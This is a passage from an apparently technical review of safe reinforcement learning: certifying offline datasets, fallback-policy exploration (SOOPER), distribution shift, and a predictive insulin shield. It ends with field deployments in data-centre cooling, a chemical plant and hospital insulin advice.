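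More labels make a certificate more likely if the score can select a group with few enough unsafe runs. On PointGoal1, 200 labels give a certificate about 65 percent of the time, and 360 would raise that to 90 percent. If more than 25 percent of runs are unsafe in every group the score could select, the chance of a certificate stays at or below 10 percent with any number of labels.

The 10 percent limit is not the probability that a certificate already issued is wrong. To measure that, Haroon and Fleming drew the 200 labels 2,000 times for each of three trained scorers:

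| Task | Draws that gave a certificate | Certificates that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 7% |
| Walker2d | 49% | under 1% |
| CarGoal1 | 33% | 13% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 100% |
| Ant | 0.4% | 100% |

On Ant and PointGoal2, the method issued a certificate only when the 200 labels happened to look better than the log. The engineer can use the same labels to estimate how often the method would issue a certificate, and should distrust a certificate if that estimate is low.

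### Four certificates and twelve policies within budget

Haroon and Fleming tested the method on 15 tasks from the DSRL benchmark. It certified its selections on four of them. On 12 tasks, including those four, the policy's average cost stayed within the budget. The other eight of these policies came from uncertified selections, so their safety is not evidence for the certificate. One reason fewer tasks were certified than stayed within budget is that the test counts a run with a cost of 26 as unsafe when the budget is 25, although copying such runs may do little harm.

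Copying every truly safe run also kept 12 tasks within budget but needed a label for every run in the log. The Constrained Decision Transformer, which needs the cost of every step, kept five within budget. When Haroon and Fleming retrained it on certified selections from the four tasks, all 36 resulting policies stayed within budget. On the two navigation tasks among those four, where it had previously exceeded the budget, its reward fell by about three quarters.

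The clip comparisons contributed less than the filtering. A classifier trained only on the 200 yes-or-no labels kept 11 tasks within budget, but training it used all the labels, so none were left for the test. The benchmark's cost function supplied all the comparisons and labels, so no people took part in the experiments.

### Why whole runs worked better than single steps

A common alternative is to keep all the data and give safer-looking steps more weight in training. Haroon and Fleming use a corridor example to show how this can fail. At every step the agent chooses a safe or a risky action, and a single risky action exceeds the budget. Suppose the agent always acts safely in 20 percent of the logged runs and chooses the safe action 70 percent of the time in the rest. The safe action then makes up 76 percent of the choices at each step across the whole log.

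A policy that copies these frequencies almost never survives 100 steps. If training gives safe actions 20 times the weight of risky ones, the policy chooses a safe action 98.4 percent of the time but completes 100 steps without a risky one in only 21 percent of runs. The necessary weight grows in proportion to the length of the corridor. A policy that copies only the runs that were safe throughout never takes the risky action.

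The experiments support this most clearly when both approaches have exact safety information. On nine of the tasks, copying the truly safe runs met the safety budget on eight, while weighting steps by their exact costs met it on two. With the learned safety value, selecting runs met the budget on eight tasks and weighting steps on seven, but weighting often greatly reduced the reward. On HalfCheetah, for example, weighting earned a reward of 544, compared with 2,124 for selection.

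Splitting each run into shorter segments didn't work either. A policy that copied only the safe segments stayed within budget on just two of the 15 tasks. Haroon and Fleming argue that avoiding danger takes a sequence of actions, and that both weighting and splitting break up these sequences.

### From certified data to a safe policy

The certificate describes the training set and does not bound the policy's cost. On Swimmer, 14.5 percent of the selected runs were unsafe, below the 25 percent limit, yet the policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. On three tasks, even training sets with no unsafe runs produced policies that exceeded the budget.

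One cause is that small copying errors build up, as with García and Fernández's helicopter. A standard bound on the added cost is $2T^2 c_{\max}\epsilon$, where $T$ is the number of steps, $c_{\max}$ the highest cost per step and $\epsilon$ the average copying error. With 1,000 steps and a maximum cost of 1, keeping the added cost below 10 would require an error below 0.000005. Haroon and Fleming acknowledge that the bound is too loose to certify a policy in practice.

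Policies trained in the same way can also differ widely in cost. On PointCircle1, three of the five policies had average costs between 4.7 and 7.3, while the other two averaged 27.6 and 59.1, above the budget of 25. The size and purity of the training set gave little indication of which policies would exceed the budget, so an engineer could find out only by running them.

### What test runs can prove

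If a policy fails independently in each run with probability $p$, it completes $n$ runs without failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ runs without a failure, the highest failure rate still allowed at 95 percent confidence is therefore

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a policy completes 60 runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure probability is about 4.9 percent, or nearly one failure in 20 runs. Lowering the limit to 1 percent takes 299 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes 2,995. These limits hold only if the runs are independent and represent the conditions of later use. An engineer who tests several policies and keeps one without failures also needs a stricter confidence level, because testing more policies raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. Thomas and colleagues tested only one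 candidate policy for the same reason.

The same approach works when some runs fail. Haroon and Fleming pooled the test runs from all 15 tasks and counted how many exceeded the budget. At 90 percent confidence, the upper limit on the probability of exceeding the budget was 22.4 percent for their policies and 62.7 percent for policies that copied the whole log. For policies trained only on truly safe runs, the upper limit was 24.3 percent.

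Bounding the average cost took many more runs, because a few runs with very high costs could change the average. With 2,000 runs of each policy, Haroon and Fleming could confirm at 90 percent confidence that all five policies were within budget on ten of the 15 tasks. Such tests are easy to run in a simulator, but on a real turbine, the engineer would have to risk the machine hundreds of times to show that the policy damages it in fewer than 1 percent of runs.

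## Exploring online with a policy learned offline as the fallback

A policy learned from a log can pass every test and still get far less reward than is possible on the machine, because pessimism can make it avoid an untried action that is both low-risk and rewarding. Further analysis of the log won't reveal such an action, so some policy has to try it, and the offline policy probably won't.

### How pessimism keeps new data out

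Many offline methods that learn a model of the environment train the policy on a penalised reward $\hat r - \lambda u$, where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and $u$ is the model's uncertainty. Suppose a familiar action has a predicted reward of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.5, and an untried action has a predicted reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 4. With $\lambda = 1$ they score 4.5 and 4, so the policy takes the familiar action. Running this policy may add thousands of records of the familiar action but none of the untried one, whose uncertainty stays at 4. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.5 changes the scores to 4.75 and 6, so the policy tries the new action, but it also halves the penalty that protects against wrong predictions.

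The best amount of pessimism depends on the online task. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared four offline policies with different balances of optimism and pessimism. The most pessimistic policy earned the highest return on the task they had been trained for, but the most optimistic one did best when the dynamics and rewards were changed. The method built on this finding keeps a pool of policies and picks one at each step, but it has no cost budget.

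*Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a critic carried over from offline training remained pessimistic during online learning, giving low and inaccurate values, while a newly initialised one improved quickly. It therefore makes sense to reinitialise a reward critic, but reinitialising a cost critic would discard what it had learned from the log about which actions are unsafe.

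Letting the offline policy learn online with no fallback is risky for a machine. In one test in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), a simulated hopping robot's performance dropped sharply at first, then recovered and ended above its starting level after a million steps. The drop might have destroyed a real robot, and there is no dependable way to avoid it. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, note that choices that work well in one setting can fail completely in another. Their framework for predicting what works agreed with the results in 45 of 63 cases. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that offline training followed by online learning is "not a loophole around safety", because the system has to meet online safety requirements as soon as it collects new data.

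A designer can instead keep the cautious policy as a backup and let a second policy explore. Recovery RL and the FARL method of Li and colleagues work this way. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues present SOOPER, which also tracks the cost already incurred and accounts for errors in its model.

### SOOPER's switching rule

SOOPER starts with a safe prior policy and uses it as the backup. This policy can be trained from logged data or in a simulator, but the training has to be pessimistic in both cases. With logged data, the training penalises both reward and cost wherever the learned model is uncertain. With a simulator, Wendl and colleagues vary the physics at random and raise the cost where the variants' predictions of the next state differ.

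The agent also learns a model of the real system, in practice a group of neural networks. Their average prediction is the model's best guess, and their disagreement $\sigma$ measures epistemic uncertainty. From this model SOOPER estimates what it would cost to take a proposed action and then follow the prior. The ideal estimate would be the worst case over every model consistent with the data, but that is too hard to compute. SOOPER instead simulates the average model and adds a penalty for uncertainty at each step:

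$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\big(c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda\,\|\sigma(s_k,a_k)\|\big)\Big], \qquad s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a .$$

At step $t$ the agent may carry out the task policy's action only if

$$\underbrace{\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k}_{\text{cost so far}} + \;\gamma^t Q_c(s_t,a_t) \;<\; d ,$$

where $d$ is the budget. Otherwise the prior takes over.

Suppose the budget is 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and the first step has cost 6. If the estimated future cost is 4, the total is $6 + 0.9 \times 4 = 9.6$ and the action is allowed. If the estimate is 5, the total is 10.5 and the prior takes over. An estimate of 5 might consist of a predicted cost of 3 and an uncertainty penalty of 2. Once new data halve the uncertainty, the estimate falls to 4 and the same action is allowed. The data can come from similar actions that the rule already allows, or from the prior's behaviour after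 it takes over.

The discount factor also reduces the weight of costs late in an episode. Ten steps in, $0.9^{10}$ is 0.35, so if the cost so far is 6, even an estimated future cost of 11 would pass. A designer who cares about late damage needs a discount factor close to 1.

### Planning with episodes that end at the handover

The switching rule keeps safety costs low, while the task policy is trained in simulation, inside the learned model, where unsafe actions do no harm. Whenever the rule would switch to the prior, the simulated episode ends and the agent receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior would earn from that point.

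Suppose the prior would earn a reward of 20 from some state. If the task policy has learned a safe continuation worth 30, it loses 10 by proposing an action that triggers the handover, so it learns to avoid such actions. If its best safe continuation is worth only 15, it does better to let the prior take over. Earlier methods also ended episodes at the handover, but their designers had to choose the final reward by hand. SOOPER also needs no cost multiplier for the task policy, because its planning problem has no separate cost constraint.

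The simulated reward also includes a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. SOOPER is thus optimistic when it plans and pessimistic when it acts. Each round of learning has four steps:

1. Run an episode on the real system under the switching rule.
2. Refit the model to all the data so far.
3. Recompute the pessimistic cost of following the prior.
4. Train the task policy in the model, with the early endings and the bonus.

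When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the agent continued to incur high costs on two tasks. With the early endings in place, it used the prior less and less often. On a task that required swinging up a pole on a cart, the agent explored too little with a small bonus and lost reward by exploring too much with a large one.

### The safety theorem and its assumptions

By the theorem, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. This holds because the agent always reserves enough budget for the prior to finish the episode. In the example, the permitted action left the total at 9.6, of which 3.6 was reserved for that action and everything the prior might do afterwards. If the agent's next proposal fails the test, the prior can take over without exceeding that reserve.

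The guarantee covers average cost, so single runs may exceed the budget. Wendl and colleagues do not limit the probability of entering particular unsafe states, which they leave to future work. Their proof assumes that once the prior takes over, it keeps control until the episode ends. The printed pseudocode does not enforce this, so a program that follows it literally differs from the algorithm in the proof.

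The theorem rests on assumptions that an engineer can check to very different degrees:

| Assumption | What a practitioner can check |
|---|---|
| Random disturbances are Gaussian and add to the next state | Mostly. The model's errors on fresh data show their size and shape in states the machine visits |
| Dynamics, reward and cost are smooth, with known constants | Very little. Data can show that a constant is too small but not that it is large enough |
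| The model is calibrated, so the true dynamics always lie within its error bounds | Only where there are data to compare |
| The prior already meets the budget | Yes, up to sampling error, by running it |
| From every state, the prior costs no more than the best safe policy | No, because nobody knows the best safe policy |

Calibration is the most important of these because the agent relies most on the error bounds in states it has never visited, where nobody can test them.

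The experiments do not meet all the assumptions: in the simulated navigation tasks, the cost jumps from 0 to 1 when the robot enters a hazard, so no finite smoothness constant exists. Wendl and colleagues also tested a different kind of noise, adding uniform random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. SOOPER stayed within budget even though the priors had been trained without this noise, which the researchers attribute to the priors' caution.

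The theorem also prescribes the uncertainty multiplier:

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{n_s})\,\beta}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $\bar C$ is at least the highest cost per step, $n_s$ is the number of state variables and $\beta$ sets the width of the model's error bounds. With $\gamma = 0.99$, four state variables, noise of 0.1 and the other constants equal to 1, the multiplier is 2,970. An uncertainty of 0.001 at a single step then adds about 3 to the estimated cost, which would trigger the prior almost constantly under a budget of 10. In the experiments the multiplier was an adjustable setting.

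A second theorem bounds SOOPER's total shortfall in reward from the best safe policy after $N$ episodes. The bound is of order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much the agent could still learn about the dynamics. The bound on the average shortfall per episode therefore approaches zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than about $N^{1/7}$.

### Results in simulation and on a race car

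Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three methods that started from the same prior. SAILR also switches to a backup policy. CRPO and a primal-dual method, which adjusts a cost multiplier, are standard CMDP methods that offer no protection during learning. Each test used five random seeds.

| Test | How the prior was made | SOOPER's result |
|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks | In a simulator with different physics | Within budget throughout on all five. Return about equal to or above that of every baseline that stayed within budget |
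| Simulated navigation (PointGoal1) | Offline, from 2 million transitions | Within budget, with a higher return than all three baselines |
| Pole on a cart, from 64-by-64-pixel images | In a simulator with different physics | Within budget, with near-optimal return |
| Real race car | In a simulator | Within budget, with about twice the prior's return |
| Real race car | Offline, from 25,000 real transitions | Within budget, with near-optimal return |

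The race car is a small remote-controlled vehicle that makes 60 decisions per second and has to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of hitting a tyre is the car's kinetic energy on impact, so a car that hits the tyres at low speed can stay within budget. The race car results are the strongest for a fallback learned from real data, but they cover one vehicle and one course, and the hardware comparison was with the prior alone.

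The prior from the simulator controlled the car while the offline log was recorded, which took about ten minutes. The experiment shows that SOOPER can work with a prior learned from a short log, but not how to obtain such a log without a reasonably safe controller. This fits the earlier finding that safe exploration needs some prior knowledge.

### A fixed policy that collects data at the edge

SOOPER changes its task policy after every episode, so an engineer can't test each version before it runs. In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) propose training a data-collecting policy entirely offline and then freezing it. The policy does its ordinary task but also visits states along the edge of the region that the log or simulator covers well. Engineers can then use the new data for another round of offline training.

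The method needs a function $U(s)$ that measures how unreliable the simulator is in each state, and a target level $U_{\text{mid}}$ where there is something to learn but the system can still recover. The obvious reward is a bonus for being at that level. But an agent can collect such a bonus by driving to one point on the edge and staying there, which Roknilamouki and colleagues call parking. They therefore reward movement. For a step $\Delta$ from state $s$, the extra reward is

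$$r' = \alpha(s)\,\langle \nabla U(s), \Delta\rangle + \beta(s)\,\langle W\nabla U(s), \Delta\rangle,$$

$$\alpha = \tanh(U_{\text{mid}} - U), \qquad \beta = 1 - |\tanh(U - U_{\text{mid}})| .$$

The gradient $\nabla U$ points towards greater uncertainty, and the matrix $W$ turns it by 90 degrees so that it points along the edge. Suppose the gradient has length 1 and the agent moves 0.1 per step. A step towards greater uncertainty earns 0.046 when $U$ is 0.5 below the target and loses 0.046 when $U$ is 0.5 above it. At the target, the first term is zero, a step along the edge in the favoured direction earns 0.1, and standing still earns nothing.

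Roknilamouki and colleagues tested this in a two-dimensional world with an unreliable region between the start and the goal. Over five training runs, the share of time the agent spent at the region's edge rose from about 10 percent to more than 75 percent, and moves into the unsafe interior fell to zero. The agent first circled the region and then headed for the goal, which it reached in nearly every episode. With a bonus for location alone, it collected data from only a small part of the edge.

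The researchers wrote the uncertainty function $U$ by hand, so the test does not show what happens when $U$ is wrong. No backup policy takes over if the agent strays. The theory bounds the time the agent spends above or below the target level, but it does not guarantee safety. In more than two dimensions the edge is a surface, and the agent may circle one narrow track on it forever. Freezing the policy has a practical advantage, because the statistical tests for a finished policy then apply to the same policy that will explore.

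### Offline practice on the dangerous parts

An older design has no safe prior at all. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent explore until it violates the safety limit too often, then make it practise offline on the situations that caused the trouble. Their method repeats these steps:

1. The agent explores online with ordinary Q-learning or its neural-network version. After each episode, a Bayesian test updates the estimated probability of a violation.
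2. If that probability is very likely above the limit, online exploration stops.
3. The algorithm groups the visited states into boxes, each labelled safe or unsafe. A box labelled unsafe may contain some safe states, but no state known to be unsafe ends up in a safe box.
4. A model checker, a program that verifies properties of a model, searches for the smallest part of this simplified model in which the agent would exceed the limit. This part is called a counterexample.
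5. The agent practises in several counterexamples, with a penalty for reaching an unsafe state, and then returns to the real environment.

For example, suppose the limit is 20 percent and 15 of the first 50 episodes end in a violation. If all violation rates were considered equally likely at the start, the probability that the true rate exceeds 20 percent is now about 96 percent, or odds of 26 to 1. The user sets the odds needed to trigger offline practice.

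The table shows the share of safe exploration and then the reward, averaged over ten runs. The middle column gives results for an earlier method that changes the reward to encourage safe behaviour. Ji and Filieri could apply this method to only two of the tasks.

| Task | Ordinary learner | Changed reward | Counterexample guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with two goals | 29.9%, 0.92 | 38.7%, 0.99 | 57.2%, 0.99 |
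| Slippery frozen lake | 33.9%, 0.55 | 40.1%, 0.54 | 44.3%, 0.59 |
| Grid with continuous positions | 54.8%, 0.75 | – | 68.7%, 0.78 |
| Mars rover | 68.1%, 0.95 | – | 77.5%, 0.86 |

Ji and Filieri report an average improvement of 40.3 percent over the ordinary learner and 29.1 percent over the earlier method. Both are relative gains, and the grid with two goals accounts for more than half of the 40.3 percent. Even with guidance, violations over all of training remained above the limit on all four tasks. The limit was 35 percent for the lake and 20 percent for the others.

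The agent discovers that a state is unsafe only by entering it. Offline practice then lowers the value of the actions that led there without forbidding them. This is acceptable for a simulated rover, but a turbine might be destroyed the first time the agent enters an unsafe state. Offline practice could still be useful alongside a backup policy, because it concentrates training on the few situations where the task policy goes wrong.

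### When the fallback is wrong or too cautious

SOOPER has no fallback beyond the prior. In the example with a budget of 10, suppose the agent estimates the future cost at 4 but the true cost is 8. The rule permits the action, and if the prior takes over at the next step, the expected total is $6 + 0.9 \times 8 = 13.2$, which exceeds the budget. This can happen when all the networks in the model make the same mistake, because they then disagree little. Such a shared mistake is more likely when the log contains no violations.

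A prior policy that exceeds the cost budget from the start is even worse. If its average cost is 12 and the agent's proposals look no better, the rule switches to the prior immediately and the episode's expected cost is 12. The rule only chooses between the two policies, so it can't produce a safe action if neither policy proposes one.

Even a safe prior can limit what the agent learns. For example, ignoring discounting, the best policy might incur a cost of 4 on the way to a narrow passage and 5 inside it, for a total of 9. If the prior would incur a cost of 8 from the entrance, then $4 + 8$ exceeds the budget of 10, and SOOPER hands control to the prior there every time, however much data it has. Wendl and colleagues state that SOOPER then converges to the best policy that is safely reachable with the given prior, which may fall short of the best safe policy.

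Caution has different effects in the prior and in the cost estimate. A cautious prior incurs little future cost, which leaves more of the budget for exploration, but its reward is low at first. In one simulated navigation task, SOOPER reached optimal performance from each of three priors with different degrees of caution.

If the agent estimates costs cautiously, its estimate reaches the budget sooner and it switches to the fallback policy earlier. On the cart task, a larger uncertainty multiplier kept costs within budget more reliably but gave a lower reward. A larger multiplier can also delay learning considerably. If uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, doubling the multiplier means the agent needs four times as many observations before it can take the same action.

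What the fallback does after taking over also affects how much the agent learns. In another navigation test, Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal, which made it harder to find. A fallback that only braked kept the robot within budget, but the robot learned more slowly than when the fallback was a prior policy trained on the larger goal. A task policy that started from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes with either fallback.

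## Safety after deployment when conditions change

SOOPER keeps collecting data and correcting its model while it runs. Engineers who train a policy on logged data usually stop updating it after testing, so nothing corrects the policy if the machine or its surroundings stop matching the log. This mismatch, called distribution shift, can come from the policy's own mistakes or from changes in the machine. Other failures start with something the log never recorded.

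### Small errors and changed dynamics

In the 2008 turbine simulation, a fuel setting of 0.5 keeps strong humming constant. Suppose the log comes from an operator who held the fuel there with humming at 4, and a policy copied from the log sets it one notch too high, at 0.55. The humming then grows by 10 percent per step. After four steps it is 5.9, well above anything in the log, so the policy has no examples to copy. If it leaves the fuel at 0.55, the seventh step is fatal.

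The same accident can happen to a policy that copies the operator perfectly. Suppose wear makes the humming build up faster, so that the factor of 2 in the turbine's equation rises to 2.2. At a fuel setting of 0.5, humming again grows by 10 percent per step, and the accident happens at the seventh step. Certificates and successful test runs from before the wear apply only to the turbine as it was then.

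### Hidden causes in the log

A log can also mislead when nothing has changed except who makes the decisions. Doctors and operators often act on things that nobody records. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) calls an unrecorded variable that influences both the action and the outcome an unmeasured confounder. If $Y$ is the outcome, $x$ the recorded state, $a$ the action and $u$ the confounder, the log shows

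$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x,a] = \sum_u P(u \mid x,a)\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x,a,u],$$

but a policy that chooses $a$ without knowing $u$ will get

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, do(a)] = \sum_u P(u \mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x,a,u].$$

Suppose half of all patients are sensitive to a drug. The records do not show which ones, but the doctor can usually tell from talking to them. A high dose harms 40 percent of sensitive patients and 2 percent of the others. The doctor gives it to 5 percent of the sensitive patients and 95 percent of the others, so the harm rate among recorded high doses is $0.05 \times 40 + 0.95 \times 2 = 3.9$ percent. A policy that gives everyone the high dose would harm 21 percent of patients.

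More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of 3.9 percent more precise. Pessimism about rare actions would not help, because half of the recorded doses are high. Importance weighting also gives 3.9 percent if the doctor's probabilities of choosing each dose are calculated from the recorded state. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) notes that the usual assumption of no hidden confounders is often false and cannot be verified from offline data.

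Some methods use recorded signals that correlate with the hidden variable. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this on simulated dosing decisions with hidden patient sensitivity. A policy that adjusted for such signals did better than one that ignored the confounding, and its advantage grew as the confounding got stronger. The recorded action may also be wrong, for example if a patient receives a different dose from the one on the chart. *Learning from the Unseen* (Bian, Zhou and Cui, 2026) uses the patient's next state as evidence of the true action. These methods need assumptions about how the signal relates to the hidden variable or true action. A randomised trial avoids confounding because it assigns treatments by chance.

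### Unrecorded harm and faulty sensors

A low recorded cost shows that a policy is safe only if the cost signal covers the harm. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) built a diabetes simulator in which an agent recommends insulin and meals. When the agent recommends a meal while blood glucose is in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, the simulator calculates the cost for that step as if there were no meal. This avoids penalising sensible meals, but it also hides the immediate risk of a large meal at 175 mg/dL. A later rise above 180 adds cost, but the algorithm then has to work out which earlier decision caused the rise.

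Sensor errors can keep harm from appearing in either the policy's input or the cost signal. The simulated glucose sensor can drift to between 0.9 and 1.1 times the true value, and the simulator blocks insulin injections when the reading is below 70 mg/dL. If true glucose is 66 mg/dL and the sensor reads 10 percent high, the reading is 73 and the simulator does not block the injection. In a real log, a cost calculated from the same reading would be zero.

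### Eight safe algorithms on unseen patients

Kwon and colleagues used the simulator to test whether policies that are safe for one patient are safe for others. The simulator has 10 children, 10 adolescents and 10 adults as virtual patients, and covers type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump and type 2 with or without one. The agent makes a decision every five minutes. It observes 14 quantities, such as the glucose reading and the time since the last meal, but not the patient's insulin sensitivity.

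They trained policies with eight CMDP algorithms. These include PPO-Lag, which adjusts a cost multiplier, and CPO, which restricts each policy update so that the estimated cost stays within the limit. For each condition and age group, the agent practised on a single virtual patient for five million steps. The researchers then tested it on the other nine patients for seven simulated days each. The table gives time in range, the percentage of time that glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL, averaged over conditions and age groups:

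| Algorithm | Training patient | Unseen patients | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | −10.6 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −11.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | −12.7 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | −10.4 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | −10.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | −8.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | −8.4 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | +2.0 |

Seven algorithms exceeded 80 percent on the training patient, but none of them did on unseen patients. They lost between 8.4 and 12.7 percentage points, or two to three hours a day. PCPO gained slightly, but this means little because it had already failed in training.

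These policies learned by trial and error in a simulator, so the study does not show how large the gap would be for policies learned from logs. It could be smaller, because a hospital log with thousands of patients covers far more variation than one virtual patient, or larger, because of hidden confounders and thin coverage. Either kind of policy can meet a cost limit on some patients and exceed it on others who respond differently to insulin.

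### The predictive shield

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield without retraining the policies. A neural network predicts glucose over the next two hours for the insulin doses that the policy favours, each combined with every possible meal size. It adapts to each patient by fitting a few weights to recent readings. What the shield does depends on current glucose:

- Below 60 mg/dL, it pushes the agent to recommend carbohydrates and no insulin.
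- From 60 to just under 80, the predictive check is off.
- At 80 or above, it penalises any action after which predicted glucose falls below 80 or exceeds an upper limit set somewhat under 180.

The table shows how many percentage points of time in range the shield added on unseen patients:

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4.7 | 13.5 | 5.2 |
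| PPO-Lag | 8.1 | 14.2 | 4.5 |
| CRPO | 7.8 | 8.0 | 11.8 |
| RCPO | 6.9 | 12.7 | 0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 5.8 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| FOCOPS | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| CUP | −0.2 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

The paper's headline gains of 13 to 14 percent for strong baselines come from one condition, type 2 patients with a pump, using CPO and PPO-Lag. Averaged over all three conditions, the gains are 7.8 points for CPO and 8.9 for PPO-Lag. In a separate test, also with patients who always follow the advice, the average gains were only 3.5 points for CPO and 5.6 for PPO-Lag, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The gains in that test were similar when patients followed only half of the advice.

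A simpler shield with fixed rules prevented more low-glucose events than the predictive shield but caused more high-glucose events. For CPO on type 1 patients, the rate of low-glucose events was 12.4 percent without a shield, 5.5 percent with the predictive shield and 1.8 percent with the fixed rules. The corresponding rates of high-glucose events were 0.3, 0.2 and 7.1 percent. The predictive shield scored better on a standard index that combines both risks, but a doctor worried mainly about dangerously low glucose might prefer the fixed rules.

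### What the shield depends on

The shield comes with a theorem about its safety margin. Low glucose starts at 70 mg/dL, and the shield's threshold is 80, which leaves a margin of $\varepsilon = 10$. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the predictor never overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ during the next two hours. Then after any action the shield permits,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\text{glucose stays at or above } 70\big) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

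Kwon and colleagues set the margin by hand at 10 mg/dL, about twice the predictor's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL in their main accuracy test. Errors were much larger in another of their tests, which separated patients by condition and age. Among patients with type 1 diabetes, the average error was 30 mg/dL for children, 16 for adolescents and 13 for adults. The average error exceeded the margin in five of the nine groups. With an error of 30, a predicted glucose of 80 could mean an actual glucose of 50, which is dangerously low.

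The theorem also covers one decision at a time, and the agent makes 288 a day. Even if $\alpha$ were 0.1 percent, adding up the risks would guarantee only that the risk for a whole day is at most 29 percent. The shield also makes a flagged action less likely without forbidding it. It multiplies the action's probability by $e^{-5}$, $e^{-10}$ or $e^{-15}$, depending on the algorithm, and then rescales all the probabilities. If the policy chooses a dangerous dose 90 percent of the time, a factor of $e^{-5}$ still leaves a 5.7 percent chance of that dose, while $e^{-10}$ leaves 0.04 percent.

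The predictive check is turned off between 60 and 80 mg/dL because small prediction errors in that range made the shield recommend carbohydrates repeatedly. In half of this range the patient already has low glucose, and the shield relies mostly on the policy it is supposed to protect against. A sensor that reads 10 percent high also delays the emergency rule until true glucose is below about 54.5 mg/dL.

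An engineer could put the same kind of shield around a policy learned offline. The predictor, which learned from simulated records in this study, would then have to learn from real logs with hidden confounders and sensor errors. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate its forecasts.

### Field evidence from buildings and factories

The best field evidence for a policy learned only from logs comes from data-centre cooling. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained to set the fans and water valves of cooling units, using 20 months of logs from one server room and 15 from another. In 2024 it ran for more than 2,000 hours in a commercial data centre. Cooling took 14 to 21 percent less energy per unit of energy the servers used than under the existing controllers,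 and the cold aisles never exceeded their 25°C limit.

The researchers first evaluated candidate policies on logged data and inspected their proposed actions without executing them. The operator then let the chosen policy control four cooling units in each room, later six, and finally all ten or eleven. Ordinary controllers ran the units that the policy did not yet control. The software discards faulty sensor data and averages each command with the previous four, which prevents sudden jumps. But the policy makes a decision every five minutes, so this averaging means a sudden command for full cooling takes 20 minutes to take full effect.

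The record covers about 83 days. Even if each day counts as an independent trial, the true violation rate could be as high as 3.5 percent of days at 95 percent confidence. The choice of method also mattered in a small test room with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22°C. Conservative Q-learning saved energy there but overheated the cold aisle, although it is designed to be pessimistic, while the policy of Zhan and colleagues stayed within the limit in six-hour tests at three server loads.

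DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane tested a learned controller on the cooling systems of two commercial facilities. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9 and 13 percent at the two sites. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the agent was trained offline because exploring in a live building is expensive and unsafe, and it treats the result as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

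A chemical plant in Japan has a much longer record, but its policy learned in a simulator built from plant data. The policy controls two valves on a distillation column that operators used to adjust about every 15 minutes. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators reviewed the system's advice for six months and entered the settings they accepted by hand. The policy then ran for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover or substandard product. It has been in routine use for more than four years, through seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C. The article was sponsored by Yokogawa, which developed the system with the plant, and gives no independent safety data.

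*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) says that real-world deployment remains rare in industrial process control. Some deployed policies also keep learning while in use. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes one that controls acidity in open algae tanks. It first learned from records of an ordinary controller and then updated itself daily on the real system, so its success isn't evidence that a frozen offline policy would have stayed safe.

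### Field evidence from hospitals and robots

In medicine, the strongest evidence is for insulin advice that doctors check. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained a policy on the records of 12,981 hospital patients. The policy learned partly by imitating doctors and partly by practising on a patient model fitted to the records. Experts compared its advice with doctors' past decisions, and doctors then assessed it at the bedside. Then 16 patients received insulin based on the policy's advice for five days. Their average blood glucose fell and none had severely low blood glucose, but the trial had no control group.

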